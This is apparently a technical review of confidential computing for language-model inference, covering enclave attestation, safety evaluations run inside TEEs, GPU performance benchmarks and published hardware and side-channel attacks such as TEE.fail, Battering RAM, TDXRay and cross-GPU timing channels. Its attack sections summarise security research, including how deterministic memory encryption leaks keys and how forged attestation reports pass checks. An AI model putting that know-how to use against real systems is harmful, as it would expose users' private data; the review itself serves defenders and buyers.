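A TEE can provide more direct evidence if the enclave program adds a hash of the weights to its attestation. The program can also add a hash of the operator's standing instructions to the model, which affect the answer too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and those instructions. The hospital could then confirm that the same model and instructions produced each summary, without seeing the weights.

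### Running safety evaluations inside a TEE

Developers and outside evaluators face a similar problem. Evaluators want to hide their test questions, because a model that has trained on them will score too well. Developers don't want to give outsiders the weights. If evaluators send the questions to an enclave and developers send the weights, the enclave can run the test and release only the scores.

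Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The test ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. A second test used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the local context. Their procedure works as follows:

1. One party rents the server and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
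2. Both parties check the enclave's attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
4. Both parties approve the code before it runs.
5. The enclave sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The code may itself contain trade secrets, so each party can hide parts of it, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list that can't send data out. The other party then has to trust the list and the software that enforces it.

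The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used GPT-2 and five rows of test data. But Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the enclave. This assumes that the cloud company can't attack the hardware by itself, an assumption ANSSI considers unsafe for confidential virtual machines. The evaluators' protection depended heavily on that assumption, because they were hiding their questions from the company that physically controlled the server. The weights never left Google's cloud, so the pilot was a weaker test of whether a developer could safely send them elsewhere.

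The paper gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. The pilot also doesn't show how the method would perform with a model that needs many GPUs.

A good score helps the hospital only if the service runs the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol to verify this. An enclave runs the evaluation and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the result in a transparency log. When the provider later serves the model, another enclave checks the weights against the record and runs only if they match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

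Their prototype was slow because it ran on CPUs, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks:

| | CPU enclave | CPU without an enclave | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

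The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times for the prototype compared with a GPU, but that ratio matches the CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the figures in the table give a ratio of about 48. The researchers expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not test one.

The lower accuracy in both CPU columns comes mainly from compressing the model and giving it a shorter context. The protocol lets a provider evaluate a compressed model and then serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. That attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, so the hospital should ask for a score from the exact weights that will process its record.

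## What benchmarks show about speed and cost

Confidential mode slows a well-tuned service by a few percent. Services running standard software can lose more than half their speed, and those that keep moving data between the CPU and the GPU also slow down a lot. The GPU still does its own arithmetic at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data or commands between chips, or from software waiting for those transfers.

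A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In decode, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Benchmarks usually report the time to the first token, the time between later tokens, and throughput, which is the total tokens per second across all users.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test runs the same model under the same load on the same machine, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Khan, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, comes close to this. They used the same eight-GPU B200 server, disks and model files in both settings. Their "on" setting combines the GPU's confidential mode with Intel TDX, so the results show the total overhead but not how much comes from the CPU and how much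 from the GPU.

Differences of a point or two between studies mean little, because single runs of the same test varied by about two percentage points. For one setting on eight GPUs, two single runs gave performance losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, while two sets of five repeats gave 3.6% and 2.8%. One early run had a larger error, showing a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, the researchers rebooted before each run.

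Percentage slowdowns are also comparable only if they use the same base. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a share of the confidential speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

*EnclaveX*, which tested an H200, probably has the same problem. It reports a throughput overhead of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64 at once, but the time between tokens rose by 73.9% and 35.2%, which would fit throughput losses of roughly 40% and 26%.

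### Results on eight B200s

Khan and colleagues ran most of their multi-GPU tests on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model. It has 229 billion weights but uses only about 6 billion of them for each token. They used other models for the remaining tests:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, well configured | 1.5% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% of throughput |
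| A 72-billion-weight model on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% of throughput in most tests |
| An 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, with stock software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps 11–13% longer |

Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so an operator who runs this model on four can halve the loss and free four GPUs for other work.

The results for MiniMax-M2.7 come from tests with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time. When Khan and colleagues cut the answers to 256 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, and a short answer leaves fewer tokens over which to spread that overhead. Because the hospital's summary would be much shorter than the record, 14% is a better first guess for its loss than 3%.

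The slowdown in training also depends on the method. With an 8-bit number format, each step took 24% longer in confidential mode. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) measured fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. Throughput fell by 18% to 21% when all the weights were updated, and by 30% to 32% when only a small set of added weights was trained. The second method involves less arithmetic per step, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

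### The cost of each command

The CPU runs a model by sending the GPU a series of commands called kernel launches, each of which starts an operation such as a matrix multiplication. Khan and colleagues found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. They attribute the increase to the encrypted command path.

To see how these delays add up, they wrote a small program that imitates one decode step for eight requests. It has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and a final output layer, which makes 181 launches. It then copies the chosen tokens back to the CPU. They ran it with separate launches and again with the entire step recorded as a single command:

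| How the CPU starts the work | Unprotected step | Confidential step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 |
| One recorded command | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 |

The paper estimates the extra time per step by multiplying the number of launches by about 12 microseconds. For 181 launches, that gives 2,172 microseconds. But the step with separate launches grew by 3,714 microseconds, so the estimate accounts for about 58% of the increase and leaves 1,542 microseconds unexplained.

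The paper doesn't break down the remainder, but nearly all of it must come from launching the operations separately. Confidential mode added only 89 microseconds to the recorded version, which does the same arithmetic and copies back the same tokens.

One likely reason is that 12 microseconds is a minimum. The paper calls it a floor and reports about 31 microseconds per launch when eight GPUs shared one protected environment. The whole increase, divided across 181 launches, is 20.5 microseconds per launch. That is close to the extra 18.6 microseconds that Verma and Drean measured on the B300, a later Blackwell GPU.

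Some of the rest probably comes from losing the overlap between CPU and GPU work. Without protection, the CPU sends commands faster than the GPU can carry them out, so most launches happen while the GPU is busy. The 181 launches should take 624 microseconds, but they made the unprotected step only 144 microseconds longer than the recorded one. In confidential mode they take at least 2,842 microseconds, more than the GPU's 2,500 microseconds of work, so the GPU has to wait for commands and the step takes longer.

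### Recording the step as one CUDA graph

The single recorded command is a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can replay. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) explains that a graph saves the CPU from making the same calls and sending the same commands each time. In CUDA 11.8, the time to launch a graph grew with the number of operations in it, but in CUDA 13.0 it stays nearly constant.

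In confidential mode, the graph replaces 181 slow launches with one. This leaves an overhead of 89 microseconds on a 2,500-microsecond step, so the penalty falls from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Production software rarely gets that close. The serving program vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In a test with a nine-billion-weight model and eight requests, this left about 185 launches per step. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it.

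Khan and colleagues point out that the difference of 2.28 milliseconds is close to 185 launches at 12 microseconds each, and treat this as confirming their rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule did not account for two-fifths of the increase in their own test program. Still, fewer launches do mean a smaller penalty. When the researchers turned graphs off altogether in vLLM, the slowdown rose from 1.50 times to 1.94 times.

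### When the CPU has to wait

At the end of each decode step, the CPU copies back the token the GPU has generated. Serving software normally prepares the next step while this copy runs. In confidential mode, the copy passes through a staging buffer and blocks the CPU until it finishes, so the GPU sits idle even though only a few bytes move.

This is the main reason for the losses of 34% to 39% with stock software. Khan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the serving program SGLang with 64 requests at a time. In confidential mode, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The partly idle GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687, and Khan and colleagues present this as evidence that confidential mode uses no extra energy. But by these figures, each token took about 29% more energy.

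The fix is to hand the copy to a separate worker thread so that the main program can continue. With this and related patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% of its performance in most tests. The largest loss was 6.5%, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured losses of 1.1% to 27.6% on a B300 and found, by contrast, that launches did not explain them. In one test with vLLM, 1,138 small copies to the GPU slowed from about 32 microseconds each to 1,389, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

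But when Yin and Wang rewrote the code to combine the copies or reuse their memory, the time per token barely changed. Turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The best unprotected setting reached 4,522, so the loss fell from 21% to 9%. This suggests that the copies looked slow in the profile mainly because the CPU's waiting time was recorded as part of them.

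They may be right to dismiss launch overhead in their own test, which handled 128 requests at a time. This doesn't hold generally, because Verma and Drean also found that launches were about 3.5 times slower on the B300, and running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead.

Yin and Wang also tried a worker thread. They write in their abstract that it recovers up to 92% of the gap, but in their figures it reached 92% of the unprotected speed, which closed about half the gap. They ran most of their tests once and had to return the hardware before they could repeat the worker-thread test.

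### Traffic between GPUs

Confidential mode also slows data exchange between GPUs that share a model. Khan and colleagues describe this as a constant overhead per byte, caused by encryption on NVLink. On four B200s, direct transfers were 11% to 18% slower in confidential mode. For operations in which all the GPUs combine or redistribute their results, they report a loss of 10%, but the losses calculated from their bandwidth figures are 16% and 13%.

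Besides the overhead per byte, each transfer between GPUs has a fixed delay, however little data it contains. The time for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Verma and Drean found a similar delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on the B300, and 9 to 13 microseconds on the H200. NVLink traffic is unencrypted on the H200, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean suspect extra work in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

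How often the GPUs incur this overhead depends on how the operator divides the model among them. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs, which must combine their results before moving to the next layer. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6, a large open model, with tensor parallelism on unpatched vLLM. With a single request, throughput in confidential mode was 59% of the unprotected level on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it was 73% on four GPUs and 68% on eight.

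Other methods place whole experts on different GPUs or give each GPU its own share of the requests. They need fewer exchanges of this kind, so they usually suit confidential mode better.

### Results on Hopper GPUs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported the first detailed measurements on Hopper, with performance losses below 7% for most queries. An H100 lost 6.9% on a Llama model with eight billion weights and nothing measurable on one with 70 billion. However, the larger model generated only 2.5 tokens per second in this set-up, or one every 400 milliseconds. A delay of a few milliseconds is too small to notice at that speed, so the result is weak evidence of how much a service running the same model at a normal speed would lose.

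In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found performance losses of 4% to 8% on an H100 running a seven-billion-parameter model. The loss shrank as they increased the number of requests and the length of the prompts. They rented the confidential and ordinary machines from Microsoft's cloud, so the results for each may come from different physical servers.

Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's Anonym found larger losses in July 2026. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, and the time to the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These delays probably reflect an overloaded server more than the time needed to read a prompt. The test sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, and the first token took about 280 seconds even without confidential computing. In a second test, which kept a fixed number of requests open, the server completed at most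 1.54 requests per second.

The second test is more useful for planning. With the larger model, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary server's throughput kept rising until 40 simultaneous requests, where it reached 1.01 per second. Near the limit, a modest loss of capacity can cause long queues. At 32 simultaneous requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity.

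#### Swapping models in and out

All of these tests kept the model in the GPU's memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) instead tested one H100 that switched between three models, as a company might do to save money. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. Once a model had loaded, the processing rate was the same in both modes, so the loss came from repeatedly sending the weights across the encrypted link. The server met a 40-second deadline for 70% of requests without protection and 50% with it.

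Transferring parts of a model or its key-value cache causes the same problem. *PipeLLM* (2024) found large losses when a model did not fit in the GPU's memory. It kept the throughput loss below 19.6% by predicting which data the GPU would need and encrypting it in advance.

### Why the published figures differ so much

Most of the delays that confidential computing adds are fixed in length, so their share of the total time depends on how long the rest of the work takes. That share falls when a large model, a long prompt or many simultaneous requests give the GPU more work per command, and rises when a faster GPU finishes the work sooner. Yin and Wang report that similar vLLM workloads lost about 10% of their performance on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

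The serving software matters at least as much. Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, measured overheads of 1% to 13% with vLLM and 3% to 66% with SGLang. Verma and Drean found the reverse because they used a version of SGLang that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. A buyer can therefore learn little from the name of the serving program without knowing its version and settings.

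Park and Thans also found that queues magnify the overhead, which was often twice as large for total time per request as for throughput. Features that help an ordinary server can add overhead to a confidential one. For example, splitting a long prompt into chunks adds encrypted exchanges. In Verma and Drean's tests on a single Blackwell GPU, speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens and then checks them together, raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70%.

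Many of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results:

| Source | Affiliation | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Confidential.ai, which develops confidential AI systems | B200 | Under 1% to 48% |
| Yin and Wang | Phala, which sells confidential computing | B300 | 1–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference | B300 and H200 | About 1% to 57% |
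| NVIDIA | The GPUs' maker | B300 | 1–8% |
| Park and Thans | Virginia Tech, with a co-author at MIT | NVIDIA GPUs with AMD and Intel CPUs | 1–66%, as reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Mozilla's Anonym | H100 | 10–18% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | ETH Zurich, with support from Intel | H100 | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | University of Murcia and IBM | H100 | 31–41%, with model swapping |
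| *EnclaveX* | TU Dresden, the cloud company STACKIT, and Scontain, whose software it uses | H200 | Roughly 26–40% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Phala, Fudan University and io.net | H100 and H200 | 0–9% |

The sellers have published their bad results, and Tinfoil's are among the worst in the table, but the sellers' headlines are more flattering than their measurements. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) summarises measurements that include losses of 25% to 28% for mixture-of-experts models.

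NVIDIA advertises that inference with confidential computing runs at up to 98% of unprotected performance. In its own test of a 397-billion-parameter model with patched software, only two of fourteen settings reached 98%, and the average loss was about 4%. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, but does not include it in its results table.

### When a CPU is cheaper

A small model can run on a confidential CPU without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on Intel processors. Throughput was 5.5% to 10.7% lower under TDX than on the same processor without a virtual machine, and 4.8% to 6.2% lower under SGX, Intel's older technology. Both tests used the processor's built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic, without which the CPU would be far slower.

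The CPU also cost less under light loads. At the cloud prices used in the comparison, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU with one request at a time, but the CPU's advantage disappeared at 128 requests. Prompt length affected that advantage even more. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length took the GPU from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper.

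CPUs become less attractive as models grow. A 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors, and generation was slower than the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token. Traffic between the processors is encrypted, and Intel's drivers placed data in the wrong processor's memory. A hospital might save money with a CPU if it summarises a few short records a day with a small model, but it would not if it needs a current large model.

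### Costs that few benchmarks cover

#### Start-up and attestation

Khan and colleagues did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or to pass attestation. These delays don't slow individual requests, but they matter to an operator who adds servers when demand rises or restarts them after a fault.

Loading the model can take much longer than it needs to. In Yin and Wang's tests on a confidential B300, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of about 63 gigabytes. A loader that prepared several encrypted channels in advance and used them in parallel took 8.4 seconds. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Khan and colleagues measured on a B200, the transfer would take only about six seconds, so most of the 287 seconds came from the software. Yin and Wang did not time the same loaders with confidential mode off, so their results don't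 show how much that mode slows loading.

#### Traffic between machines

The largest services spread a model over several servers, or use some servers for prefill and others for decode. Both methods depend on moving data quickly between servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU servers, compared with 40 without protection, because all the traffic must pass through the CPUs. Encrypting the network connection can slow transfers further. None of these studies measured a complete multi-server service. Direct device access through TDISP could let traffic bypass the CPUs once GPUs and network cards support it.

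#### Long prompts

Khan and colleagues tested prompts of up to 32,768 tokens, while most of the other benchmarks stopped at about 8,000 or fewer. Their results at that length vary widely:

| Model and set-up | Answer length | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, recommended settings | 2,048 tokens | None measurable |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, attention layers split in pairs | 256 tokens | 14.5% |
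| Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, attention layers not split | 256 tokens | 1.9% |

The paper attributes the difference between the last two rows to how the GPUs divide the model. That is plausible, but the rows also differ in the model and the number of GPUs. A hospital that sends a patient's entire file and asks for a short summary should ask for a test with long prompts and short answers, because the claim that long prompts add no overhead is based on tests with long answers.

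#### Price per token

If a server costs the same per hour in both modes, any lost throughput raises the price of each token. A 3% loss adds about 3%, but a 39% loss adds 64%.

Phala's *Pricing* lists confidential GPUs from $4.40 an hour. At that rate and the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, Mistral-7B would cost about $0.99 per million tokens in confidential mode and $0.84 without it. The increase matches the 17.7% they reported because they calculated the speed difference as a percentage of the confidential-mode speed. That base is unusual, but it is the right one for a buyer who wants to know the extra cost.

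Actual prices are harder to interpret because they reflect more than the cost of protection. They also depend on the seller's margin, how busy its servers are and how it runs the model. SCRT Labs' *Simple, Transparent Pricing* lists confidential inference with DeepSeek-R1 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. To isolate the cost of protection, a buyer would need the same seller's price for running the same model on the same hardware without protection.

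## What laboratory attacks have broken

The most damaging attacks on confidential inference so far have targeted parts of the system outside the GPU. In 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a key from an Intel server, then used the key to make unprotected workloads pass attestation for NVIDIA confidential computing. Other experiments have found smaller leaks, some on systems without confidential mode. How much a result matters to the hospital depends on what access the attacker needs and who has it.

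### Software on the host

Gu and colleagues identified six paths for messages between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, and examined them on an H100 with confidential mode on. For the main command path, they dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, which showed what a hostile host would see.

| Data path | What stayed protected | What the host could see or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents of commands and replies | Headers, sequence numbers and the markers for the next command; altering the markers could skip, repeat or reorder commands |
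| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a new fault occurs |
| Moving memory pages between CPU and GPU | The page-moving commands and their queues | Queue data and completion signals on the set-up channel to SEC2, the GPU's security processor |
| Erasing freed memory | The commands' integrity, through signatures | The commands themselves and the signals that report completion |
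| CUDA, which carries prompts, weights and the model's operations | Unknown | Unknown |

The first five paths mostly carry management traffic. A host could use their weaknesses to learn when the GPU is busy and roughly what the driver is instructing it to do, but they do not reveal a prompt. In 4,394 transfers through the GPU System Processor, for instance, those of up to 256 bytes took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took much longer.

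Tampering is a more serious possibility. A host might use the set-up channel to redirect SEC2 to malicious instructions, although SEC2 checks signatures and may refuse to run them. A host could also forge the signal that erasure is complete. In principle, the driver might then reuse memory that still holds part of the hospital's record.

The record itself travels by the CUDA path, where the researchers could establish the least. They list five kinds of CUDA data that need protection: users' data, the code of GPU programs, the programs' arguments, their launch settings, and the command queues. Because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, they could not confirm that it protects all five. Their results are reassuring for the payloads they could inspect, but leave open whether the data the hospital cares about most is protected. They reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA and recommended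 encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences.

#### Watching the CPU at work

The host can also watch the processor that runs the virtual machine. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, down to a single 64-byte cache line. The data stays encrypted, but the pattern of accesses can depend on it. To split a prompt into tokens, for example, software looks up pieces of the text in a table, so the entries it reads may reveal the words. Hornetz and colleagues single out language-model inference on users' prompts as a workload at risk when the hypervisor is untrusted.

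This attack works with protection on and needs only the access that every cloud company already has. Intel responds in its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope. Both responses leave the problem to the developers of the serving software. Hornetz and colleagues object that these developers lack practical tools even to measure such leaks. Hornetz and colleagues also suggest changing the hardware to label cached data with its owner's encryption key, which would remove one of the timing signals.

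#### Stealing an attestation key without touching the server

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret seed behind its attestation key. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from that seed. Someone with the seed could therefore sign a report showing fully patched firmware, whatever the machine is running.

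The result covers only the Milan generation, and a cautious verifier could refuse reports from those processors. It still weakens the argument that key theft requires someone to enter the data centre.

### A neighbour on shared hardware

Cloud companies often divide expensive hardware among customers. Two studies from late 2026 show that one customer can learn about another by timing its own work.

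*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory and moves busy pages closer to the GPU. The GPU can be split into isolated partitions, but customers in different partitions still share these counters and the driver that moves the pages. An attacker in one partition can detect activity in another by timing how long the attacker's own pages take to move.

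The researchers used this method to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. They also estimated the number of tokens in a request, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That test used a single small model, 20 prompts and one request at a time, so a busy service would be a much harder target.

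NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection, and they are right, since the leak comes from the counters and the driver. They propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating the driver's work for each customer.

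Separate GPUs do not fully prevent timing leaks. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a spy program on one GPU and a language model on another. Both GPUs used the same memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to the server's main memory. When the model's GPU wrote to many different memory pages, the spy program's reads slowed by at least a few billionths of a second.

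The spy could use these delays to estimate how long each answer was:

| What the spy tried to learn | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of each answer | Correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 across five models, when the spy could separate the requests |
| Whether it could separate the requests | Six of nine fresh runs with the three larger models |
| Whether the model refused a request | 95.5% balanced accuracy with the smallest model; nothing learned from Mistral-7B, which gave full-length answers |
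| Activity of a production system (vLLM, moving its key-value cache to main memory) | No better than chance |

A refusal is sensitive because it suggests the user asked for something the model treats as forbidden. The attack needed steady traffic of more than about 2 gigabytes per second from the GPU to main memory, and it failed when requests came close together. Placing the two customers on different memory controllers almost removed the signal.

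In both studies, the spy and the victim shared an operating system. In confidential mode the victim would have its own, inside a confidential virtual machine, so the results do not show that a confidential service leaks. Song and colleagues found no signal when data passed through a staging buffer, which suggests that their attack might fail against an H100 in confidential mode. If future GPUs use TDISP to read private memory directly, they will stop using those buffers, and someone should repeat the test. Encryption hides the contents of data but not its timing, so confidential mode gives no general protection against leaks of this kind.

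Other researchers have changed data in GPU memory instead of inferring it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in nearby rows. Nazaraliyev and colleagues list five such attacks on GPUs. The first, GPUHammer, made machine-learning models less accurate. Two later ones corrupted the GPU's page tables to gain extra privileges, and the most recent worked despite error-correcting memory. GPUHammer targeted GDDR, the memory in many workstation cards, while the H100 uses HBM. Nazaraliyev and colleagues do not mention confidential mode when summarizing these attacks, so the attacks are a reason to test protected GPUs but do not show that the protection fails.

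### Physical access to the memory

An attacker who can open the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, and observe or alter the encrypted traffic.

Attacks on the memory bus are older than confidential GPUs. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes one that exploited memory addresses, which processors leave unencrypted even when they encrypt the data. Some programs reveal secrets through the addresses alone. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that earlier estimates put the price of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss.

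Three attacks in 2025 changed that:

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Intel Xeon and AMD | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 |
| What the interposer did | Read encrypted traffic | Redirected memory accesses | Read encrypted traffic |
| What the attackers could obtain | Secrets protected by SGX, including attestation keys | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX; AMD's protection also failed | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
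| Cost of equipment | Up to about $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |

Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, while KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM (Keysight, *Security Highlight*, 2025). Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an access the CPU treats as harmless reaches protected data. According to SecurityWeek, the attack's developers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

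#### Why the encryption leaks

An attacker does not have to break the cipher to read secrets from encrypted memory. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext C depends only on the key K, the physical address A and the data P:

C = E(K, A, P)

Writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext as long as the key doesn't change, so an observer can see when a value repeats. If the observer also knows what the program stores at that address at certain moments, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values.

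Suppose a program signs a message by working through its secret key four bits at a time. Each group of bits selects one of 16 entries in a table, and the program copies that entry to a fixed address in memory. The observer sees one of 16 ciphertexts at each step. After matching each ciphertext to its entry, the observer can recover the key from the sequence.

Such routines remain exposed even when programmers make them take the same time whatever the secret is, a common protection, because they still write values that depend on the key. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a routine of this kind in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but someone reading the wires can still see it.

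Fresh encryption would add a counter that changes with every write, so that the same value encrypts differently each time. The H100's encrypted link to the CPU already works this way. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did too, but it supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption as part of an effort to raise that limit to one terabyte.

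#### How one CPU key undermines the GPU's attestation

TEE.fail extracted a provisioning certification key from a fully patched machine with Intel's best status, "UpToDate". This key certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, so the researchers could sign a report for a virtual machine that did not exist. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged such a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at the highest trust level.

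The GPU's own key stayed safe, but the combined check of CPU and GPU relies on the measured software in the virtual machine. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can falsely claim that this software is running, and pair the forged report with a genuine one from a confidential GPU in another computer. Because both signatures are valid, the hospital sends its record to an unprotected machine.

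Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX. One was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran outside any TEE. An attacker with one stolen key can imitate many servers, because an ordinary verifier checks that a genuine Intel chip signed the report but not which chip.

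An attacker can also skip attestation and take secrets directly. The researchers extracted a private key from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain system that uses SGX, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. In confidential inference, the equivalent target would be the private key that the virtual machine keeps in main memory to decrypt the hospital's prompts.

None of the three attacks read the GPU's memory, which is inside the chip's package, where an interposer can't reach it. The cheap attacks have so far succeeded against memory that is encrypted and easy to reach.

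### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD say these attacks are outside the scope of their products. Intel (2025) decided not to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect integrity or prevent replay. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation.

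The chip makers have a reasonable case, because they published these limits years before the attacks and designed server TEEs for data centres with guards and locked doors. A remote attacker cannot insert an interposer. Even physical access is not always enough, since TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). At a large cloud company, different people may repair the servers and administer their software, so an insider might need an accomplice.

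Critics answer that the cloud company controls the guards, the locks and the kernel. Confidential computing was supposed to make trusting that company unnecessary. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. TEE.fail is also quick, taking three minutes according to the description on Schneier on Security and about 15 according to the Ethereum forum post.

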